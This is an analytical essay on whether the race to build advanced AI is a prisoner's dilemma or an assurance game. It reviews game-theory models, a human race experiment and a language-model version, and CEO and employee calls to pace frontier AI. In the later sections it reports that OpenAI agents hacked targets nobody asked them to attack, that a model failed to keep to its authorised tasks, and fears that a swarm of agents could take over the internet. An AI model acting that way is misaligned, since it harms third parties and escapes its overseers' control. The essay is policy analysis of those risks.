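The AI race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risks of racing lower the value of racing alone. Supporters of racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a small lead may not be enough. A rival could also sabotage the project or steal the model, since AI companies can't yet keep out a well-resourced state. An extremely rapid improvement in AI might produce a bigger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system.

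Racing alone and joint restraint are then tied at 3. The last change, which I would trust least, breaks the tie.

The 5 is the value for countries that already cooperate, with inspections, joint research and perhaps sanctions against cheats. Two countries that just happened to hold back would not get all of this value, so part of the agreement's appeal depends on it already working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that assuming the opponent will race may provoke a race.

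Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman arrive at the same game more directly in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that both states would rather cooperate than defect, and each should defect only if the other does. An AI powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it goes wrong, so the paper's summary concludes that the assumptions that make racing seem necessary "are the very reasons it is unwise".

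Their proposed solution is verification, which they expect to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of a state's ordinary economy. That is plausible for a secret government project. It is much less so for a waiting period, where inspectors would have to detect a company using its new model in its own research.

### Two models with thresholds

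Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before two self-interested states would pause. Their answer depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the laggard (Δ),
- the winner's advantage (*W*), from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything,
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*), measured against a safe win, which counts as 1, and
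- technological uncertainty (σ), which makes the result depend less on who is ahead or in a hurry.

Each state chooses once, either to pause or to race. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it causes a catastrophe for both states, and if it paused, there is none. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning. For two evenly matched states, that chance rises from 50% to about 82% when σ is 0.1 but only to about 68% when σ is 0.2, so there is less to gain by racing at the higher σ.

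These assumptions produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does. In Trust, which is an assurance game, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma and some cases in which the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race regardless. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

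The paper's formulas give the following values of *C* for two evenly matched states, in the three settings that its authors plot.

| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

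Even in the least favourable of these settings, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That is a low threshold if losing control could mean extinction. A state should give up racing before the expected value of racing "turns negative", which is when *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the paper, says racing loses its appeal. At the threshold of 1.6, racing against a rival that pauses is still worth about 0.5, but a joint pause is also worth 0.5.

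Subversion arises only when one state is ahead of the other. If the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and the leader would have a 90% chance of winning when both states made the same choice, Subversion covers values of *C* from about 1 to 3.7. It also complicates the test for a coordinating limit. The laggard would rather both states paused than both raced, but a common rule would still leave it worse off, because the leader is going to pause anyway and the rule would only take away the laggard's chance to catch up. Comparing those two outcomes is misleading here, because nobody expects both states to race.

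The results depend on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes such as extinction or permanent loss of control. These estimates of the danger don't measure how much of it a pause would remove, and the model assumes that a pause removes all of it. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Of its seven authors, two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and another is Dung. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and they expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

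*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model, with a less definite result than the title suggests. Two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first, and it receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of building AGI first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk.

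A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 20%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, before counting the added risk. If the risk reduces that gain by 1, a country gets 6 when both are careful and 7.4 when it accelerates alone, so it accelerates. If the risk reduces it by 3, a country gets only 5.4 by accelerating alone, so neither has a reason to accelerate while the other is careful.

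Harmony can't occur in this model. Both countries face the full risk of catastrophe as soon as either accelerates, so a country whose rival has accelerated adds no risk by joining in. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a country will always want to accelerate if it expects its rival to, but that follows from this assumption. If a second reckless project made a catastrophe more likely, as they acknowledge it might, a country could have reason to stay careful on its own. In a rough model by Grace, one side puts everything into speed, AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of the other side's safety work reaches its rival. The other side still does best by putting everything into safety and letting its rival win.

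Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, so their model leaves out the kind of disagreement that can divide a regulator from a racer. They list this assumption among the model's limitations.

### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

Someone can take the dangers of AI seriously and still believe that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because racers act on the payoffs they believe in. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, makes this point about the people who decide whether to build AI. It accepts that the true payoffs may be those of a stag hunt, because racing makes it harder to keep control of AI, but it treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma for as long as both players believe they can race and win. This is a serious possibility, since confident people are probably more likely than worried ones to end up running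 an AI company.

RAND's *c* measures only the danger that acceleration adds. Suppose an official thinks AGI has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe if countries hurry and a 28% chance if they are careful. She is very frightened, but her *c* is small, so she may well want to accelerate while the other side takes care. The rule of thumb about disasters nine or ninety-nine times as bad as victory doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that joint restraint avoids the danger altogether.

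The same racers can therefore be in different games over different limits. A ban on superintelligence, if it worked, would remove nearly all of the danger from superintelligence, and a company that broke it alone would bring all of it back. That looks like an assurance game to anyone who greatly fears superintelligence. A 90-day waiting period removes only part of the danger. A company that waits only 80 days adds very little risk, and the ten days it gains may matter a lot in a close race. Its rivals can reason the same way and cut another ten days. A company that would never race alone towards superintelligence might still cheat on a waiting period, so the waiting period would need penalties.

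Leaders' interests may also differ from those of the countries or companies they lead. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president faces an election every four years, which can make short-term gains matter more to the president than the country's long-term interest. A chief executive whose company is short of money might also put short-term gains first. A catastrophe would hurt these leaders as much as anyone, but the benefits of being first would go to them in particular.

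These arguments make the prisoner's dilemma quite plausible for pacing and waiting periods, and less so for a ban on systems that the racers themselves think could kill them. Either way, a common limit would coordinate the racers. It would override both racers' preferences only in a deadlock, where both prefer a joint race, and neither formal model allows for one. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states that pause have the same chances of winning as two that race, for an equally large prize and without the danger, so joint restraint is bound to look better. In RAND's model, two careful countries get the same AGI as two hasty ones without incurring *c*. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c*, which would make both countries prefer a joint race, but dismiss it as implausible because it would mean that uncontrolled AI was good for everyone.

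A racer can also prefer a joint race to joint restraint simply because it wants the benefits of AI sooner. That is why a successful joint race was worth 7 in the worked example and joint restraint only 6. A delay of a few years could ruin a company with large debts, even if every rival had to wait too. Grace mentions people who believe that advanced AI will bring very long lives. If they are right, people alive now might die just before it arrives if it is delayed, even though future generations would lose little.

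## When restraint can hold without compulsion

Companies that prefer joint restraint may be able to keep to it without a legal penalty if they notice quickly enough when one of them breaks it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a law seems necessary. But AI companies choose again every week, and each can speed up when it sees another do so. A company that breaks a truce therefore has the advantage of racing alone only until its rivals notice.

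### A race in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

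A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per year, either stays constant or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, each firm earns profits at the rate

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability),

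where *α* is larger than *β* and both are positive. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, but equal progress by both raises the profits of both at the rate *α* − *β*. So a joint race is not pure waste, as it was in the arms race where neither side gained. It makes both firms richer for as long as nothing goes wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the firms discount future profits at *r* = 10% a year, that *α* − *β* is 5%, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed (*g* = 0.5). If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 2.5% a year and there is no danger. For two firms that start level at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/0.075, or 13.3 times a firm's current annual profit. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, joint racing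 is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + hazard) times that profit.

| Hazard per year | Joint racing | Joint pacing | What the firms prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Both would rather race |
| 2.5% | 13.3 | 13.3 | Indifferent |
| 4% | 11.1 | 13.3 | Both would rather pace |
| 6% | 9.1 | 13.3 | Both would rather pace |

If the risk of disaster is below 2.5% a year, a law that made the firms pace their development would override both of them. A risk of 2.5% a year is not negligible, because it adds up to a 22% chance of disaster within ten years.

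The real hazard would probably grow as the firms got further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If *R* is the value of joint racing per unit of current profit, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*). For example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point for every year that the firms race, *R* is about 10.9 and the effective hazard is about 4.2%. Because the firms discount the future, distant dangers count for less in this figure.

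The effective hazard determines which kinds of behaviour can last, in the sense that neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent joint pacing can't last, and racing can.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can last.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't.

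In the example, the lower cutoff is 2.5%, the point at which the firms start to prefer pacing. The upper cutoff depends on *α* itself, not just on the difference between *α* and *β*. If *α* is 10% and *β* is 5%, the upper cutoff is 5%.

### Why two willing firms may still race

While each firm can see the other's capabilities, the lower cutoff for sustainable pacing is the same as the point of indifference. This matters because if the cutoff were higher, there would be a range of hazards in which both firms wanted to pace but neither could trust the other to do so. They would then be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need a penalty.

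If one firm starts racing at a hazard of 4%, its rival sees this at once and races too. The first firm never builds up a lead, so it can't get the most tempting result in the prisoner's dilemma, racing while the other side waits. Instead it gets a joint race worth 11.1, less than the 13.3 it could have had by keeping to the truce.

But willing firms can still end up racing when the effective hazard is between 2.5% and 5%. Suppose each expects the other to race forever. A firm that slows down from a level start falls behind without reducing the danger, because the danger depends on the more capable firm, which is now its rival. So it makes sense for each firm to race, though both would be better off pacing, much as in an assurance game. A public agreement might be enough to change what they expect of each other, since neither wants to stop pacing once both have started.

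When the hazard is above 5%, a firm in the lead would rather slow down and let its rival gain on it than race past the threshold without pausing. This still isn't harmony, because a firm level with a determined racer gains nothing by waiting alone, however high the hazard.

These results also depend on how far the firms have passed the safety threshold. A pause doesn't make existing models safe, so the danger continues until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 4%, two equally advanced firms in the worked example would both prefer to pause if safety could catch up within about three years. If it would take longer, both would rather keep racing. A law requiring a pause could therefore help the firms coordinate if they had only just passed the threshold, but override their preferences if it came a few years later.

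Faster safety research helps without restricting anyone. If safety advanced at 80% of the firms' top speed, they would give up less growth by pacing, and the lower cutoff would fall from 2.5% to 1%. When the hazard is constant, the firms' patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. When the hazard grows with distance, more patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the later dangers of a race.

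A private agreement between the firms is not always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns making risky advances than by pacing. Two firms that cooperate well might therefore choose to take turns.

They could choose it because each firm in this model counts only its own loss from disaster, which is its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms gave any weight to the harm suffered by society. At a hazard of 1%, racing is worth 3.3 years' profit more to a firm than pacing. If the firm also counted a one-off loss to other people when disaster struck, discounted at the same 10%, it would prefer pacing if that loss exceeded about 37 times its current annual profit. A worldwide catastrophe would cost far more than that. So at a hazard of 1%, protecting third parties is a very strong reason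 for a limit, even though the firms' own wishes don't support one.

### Hidden progress

AI companies can often see what their rivals have released, but not what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by supposing that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, after which the firm deploys its new AI system and its rival learns about it. A firm that cheats can now race for that whole period while its rival is still pacing. When the rival finds out and starts racing, it cannot catch up, because both firms have the same top speed.

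If firms can hide their progress for long enough, the missing band appears, in which both prefer to pace but each would cheat. Its width depends on how much the firms take from each other. The next table uses the paper's formula with the same *r*, *g* and *α* − *β* as before. In the mild rivalry, *α* is 10% and *β* is 5%. In the fierce rivalry, they are 55% and 50%.

| How long progress stays hidden | Lowest hazard at which pacing lasts, mild rivalry | Lowest hazard at which pacing lasts, fierce rivalry |
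|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Six months | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| One year | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Both firms prefer pacing above 2.5% in every row, because the value of moving together depends only on the difference between *α* and *β*. Fierce rivalry doesn't change this preference, but it makes pacing harder to achieve by making a secret lead more valuable.

In a fierce rivalry with six months of secrecy and a hazard of 3%, joint pacing is worth 13.3 and joint racing 12.5, but cheating on a firm that is pacing is worth 14.1, so the firms are again in something like a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty would solve it, and so would letting each firm see the other's progress sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Inspection can replace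 compulsion for firms in this band, but not for firms that would rather race together, because they would learn from the inspectors only that their rival was racing too.

The model may make restraint look easier than it is. It assumes that a hidden AI system produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. A real company can use an unreleased system for research, which is the reason for the proposed waiting period. A firm that cheated might then pull further ahead even after its rival had begun to race, so the threat of a race would deter it less.

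Another weakness of voluntary restraint is the threat that enforces it. In the version with hidden progress, at moderate hazards, a firm that sees its rival break the truce races forever. This threat sustains the truce if nobody makes a mistake. But if an evaluator misreads a test, or a company accidentally exceeds the agreed pace, the error triggers a race that endangers everyone. Fining the offending company would do less damage, which is a reason to want a law even where firms could maintain restraint without one.

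An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither can see clearly whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. They keep racing because they can't check whether the other has stopped, even though each would stop if it knew the other had.

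### People who could see each other's moves

People may not hold back even when they have the opportunity. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether members of the public would. They recruited 471 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of their understanding of the rules.

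Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward a step and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. They saw each other's choice before the next round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had moved further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

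Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, *p*, of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules let us work out which game each group was playing. Two players who always choose Safe tie, and over nine rounds they get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two players who always choose Unsafe also tie, but they keep their 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 points only if there is no setback, so they average 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a setback. The two averages are equal when *p* is 1 − 59/68, about 13%, and joint safety gives the higher average only when *p* is above that level. If one player is always Unsafe and the other always Safe, the Unsafe player averages 121.6(1 − *p*) and the Safe player gets 5.4.

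| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

Players who choose one action for the whole race face a prisoner's dilemma between about 13% and 52%, but no group was tested in that range. At 10%, both players do slightly better if both race, so a rule requiring Safe would override their preference if they cared only about points. At 60% and 90%, the same rule would leave both much better off than if both raced.

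Restraint was also harder because players could change their minds during the race. Someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who always chose Safe, would win by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60%, the chance of a setback would be under 7%, and the player would expect about 103 points instead of 59. A winner-takes-all prize rewards small amounts of cheating, like a company cutting a 90-day wait to 80 days. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always choosing Safe was not an equilibrium in any group. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to start Safe and then copy the other player's last move, while at 60% both equilibrium strategies started Unsafe.

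From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe that often even though they could see everything their rivals did and stood to get 59 points each from joint safety and only about 7 from a joint race.

The main hypotheses failed. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. A separate gambling task, designed to measure how much risk people like to take, also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

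Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and about 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in racing between the groups is statistically significant in the raw data but not in the regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, so it is weak evidence that lower risk leads people to race more.

The other player's last move did seem to matter. In one regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. This analysis was exploratory, and in the type of regression that the researchers had planned in advance, the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but that effect was significant only when the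 regression included each player's first choice. I trust the finding about copying more, because people behave in much the same way in many other repeated games.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models differed from one another far more than the average human differed from the middle of the range.

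| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a difference that its average doesn't show. This pattern roughly matches the calculation about joint safety, though that doesn't prove the model made the calculation. The model also had an advantage over the human players, since its rival was a copy that tended to make the same choices.

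Other results suggest that the models' choices may not reflect strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the comparison, so the larger ones may have understood the game better.

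Wording also had a large effect. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested for this, describing the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's appetite for risk, as measured by the gambling task, had almost no relation to how they played. These results aren't directly comparable, because an instruction differs from a disposition, but the model results show that a researcher can get nearly any level of restraint from some models by changing a sentence.

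Neither experiment shows whether real AI companies prefer joint restraint, because the researchers set the payoffs. They also left out the harm to others that makes the AI race a public concern. A setback in this game hurts only the player who suffers it, and a player can avoid it altogether by losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, falling behind does not protect a firm, because the leader's disaster ruins both firms.

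The human experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that rivals often fail to show restraint even when they can see each other's moves and both would gain from it. The players had only a few rounds, a few pounds at stake and no way to talk. Companies can negotiate, sign contracts and hire inspectors, which should make restraint easier, but they also have many more ways to cheat and much more to gain by cheating. The results from language models are less useful as evidence about companies. They might become directly relevant if companies let such models make decisions about research, but they would then apply only to particular models with particular instructions.

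### Critical mass

The race considered so far has two sides, and restraint by only one of them is either useless or temporary. With more racers, some may benefit from holding back even if the rest do not. Schelling, who gave the example of hockey players wanting a helmet rule, also considered how large a group must be before restraint benefits its members even if everyone outside it carries on. The smallest such group is the critical mass.

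In a simple example with ten AI companies, each one that holds back loses business worth 7 but makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten race, each gets 0 by this measure. If three hold back, each of the three gets 3 × 2 − 7 = −1, which is worse than if all ten had raced. If four hold back, each of the four gets 4 × 2 − 7 = 1, so four is the critical mass, the smallest number of companies that gain by holding back together.

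The other six companies get 8 each without joining the deal, and each of the four members is tempted to leave because it would get 6 instead of 1 if the other three continued. The four can prevent this by agreeing that the deal ends for everyone if membership falls below four. Each member would then get 0 if it left, so it stays. The agreement needs no fines or government enforcement, but each member must be able to find out if another has left.

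The same clause doesn't protect a larger group. If five companies hold back, each gets 3. If one of them leaves, the other four still gain by continuing, so the one that left gets 8. Voluntary restraint can therefore get stuck at four companies, even though each company would get 13 if all ten held back. A law that bound all ten would raise even the six free riders from 8 to 13, so they have as much reason to vote for it as they had to stay out of the agreement.

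How many companies make up the critical mass in AI depends on where the danger comes from. The example assumes that every company adds its own share. That seems reasonable for accidents and thefts, since each careless laboratory is another chance for something to go wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable system. If that is right, the critical mass is every company at the frontier, because if nine of ten evenly matched companies paused, the tenth would still advance the frontier and the danger would grow as fast as before.

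Companies that are well behind don't have to join a pause at first. If a few leaders are six months ahead of everyone else, they can pause for up to about six months before an outsider overtakes them. A single leader can do the same on a smaller scale, as Anthropic did when it delayed a model by six weeks. Pausing uses up the lead, and once the followers catch up, they have to join for the pause to continue. If one of them is a true holdout, which would rather race even if all the others stopped, inspection and reassurance won't persuade it to join. Even a group with no holdouts may need some help from the government, at least an assurance that competition law allows rivals to agree to slow down.

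## What the racing companies and states want

A law can solve a coordination failure in the AI race only if each racer would rather have everyone hold back than have everyone race. Since the summer of 2026, the companies and governments involved have given very different signs of whether they would.

### The chief executives

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. His view had since changed because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over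 the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, but Amodei presented limits on speed as something for companies to adopt together, which is consistent with a conditional preference for slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

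The replies came within nine hours, and some committed their writers to more than others. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which commits him to nothing, although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI too would let in evaluators, and said it need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. He had also just told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

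David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That doesn't follow, because a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do would refuse the dare too. A fairer test is whether the companies try to reach an agreement among themselves. Amodei did call for that. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together while they wait for legislation. But he also warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, since competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less.

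### The employees' letter

On 28 July, six weeks before Amodei's essay, people who work for the racing companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

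On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signature list, which had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The number rose to 1,224 a day later and eventually to at least 1,324, the figure that the blogger Simon Willison gives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company, which uses LinkedIn to estimate staff numbers.

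| Company | Estimated staff | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 5,600 | 546 | roughly 1 in 10 |
| OpenAI | about 10,500 | 350 | roughly 1 in 30 |
| Google DeepMind | about 10,200 | 199 | roughly 1 in 50 |

These are small minorities, but they include many of the people in charge of the research. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed or never seen the letter. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence among the leading companies, Musk's xAI, which makes Musk's three words in September seem rather insubstantial.

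Zhao's signature doesn't commit Meta, because employees don't decide what a company does. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future". By September Altman was saying that "we need to pace the frontier".

The letter is better evidence that its signatories feel trapped than that they want any particular limit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz praises this drafting because it let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act, and without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Signatories may therefore want more than the letter requests.

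Some signatories added comments, and a few of them want more than the text they signed asks for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signs as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Probably the plainest regret about racing came from Geoff Penington, another OpenAI employee, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

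### Pacing without a pause

Many people who want to slow AI down do not want to stop it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

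In Part 2 of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argues that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. If every country paused, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would. Unless he gives those two little weight, a pause that bound everyone would still override Anthropic's preference, although a speed limit that bound everyone would satisfy it.

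Amodei's September essay offers some evidence on the other side. It sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists a full pause as the highest. The lower levels, starting with the easiest, are a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, shared testing of models before release, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Listing a pause as a conceivable treaty doesn't show that Amodei wants one, so the essay doesn't answer Mowshowitz's question about a pause that everybody joined.

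Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would stop even if its rivals did not. It therefore continues because it believes it can build AI safely, and a treaty or inspections that reassured it about its rivals would not change that belief. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The two men disagree about a pause largely because they disagree about how hard the safety research is.

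### Holding back alone

A promise to slow down if others do is easy to make when the others are unlikely to join. Cases where companies have held something back are better evidence of what they want.

In 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it for fear of starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* recounts how OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and a race began anyway. Withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

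Since then, Anthropic has made its promises more dependent on its rivals. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches. The post predicted that at least one rival never would.

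Even so, Anthropic has continued at times to hold back alone. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, came later, as did the 14-day waiting period.

OpenAI has also stopped some work without waiting for anyone else to do the same. After the attack on Hugging Face, it shut down the research prototype involved, which it had never meant to sell. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Reuters reported that decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI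 model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes, although a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. These releases don't strictly contradict a wish for pacing, which Amodei says does not mean halting technical progress, but they don't confirm one either, since a company that privately wanted no slowdown would have released the same models.

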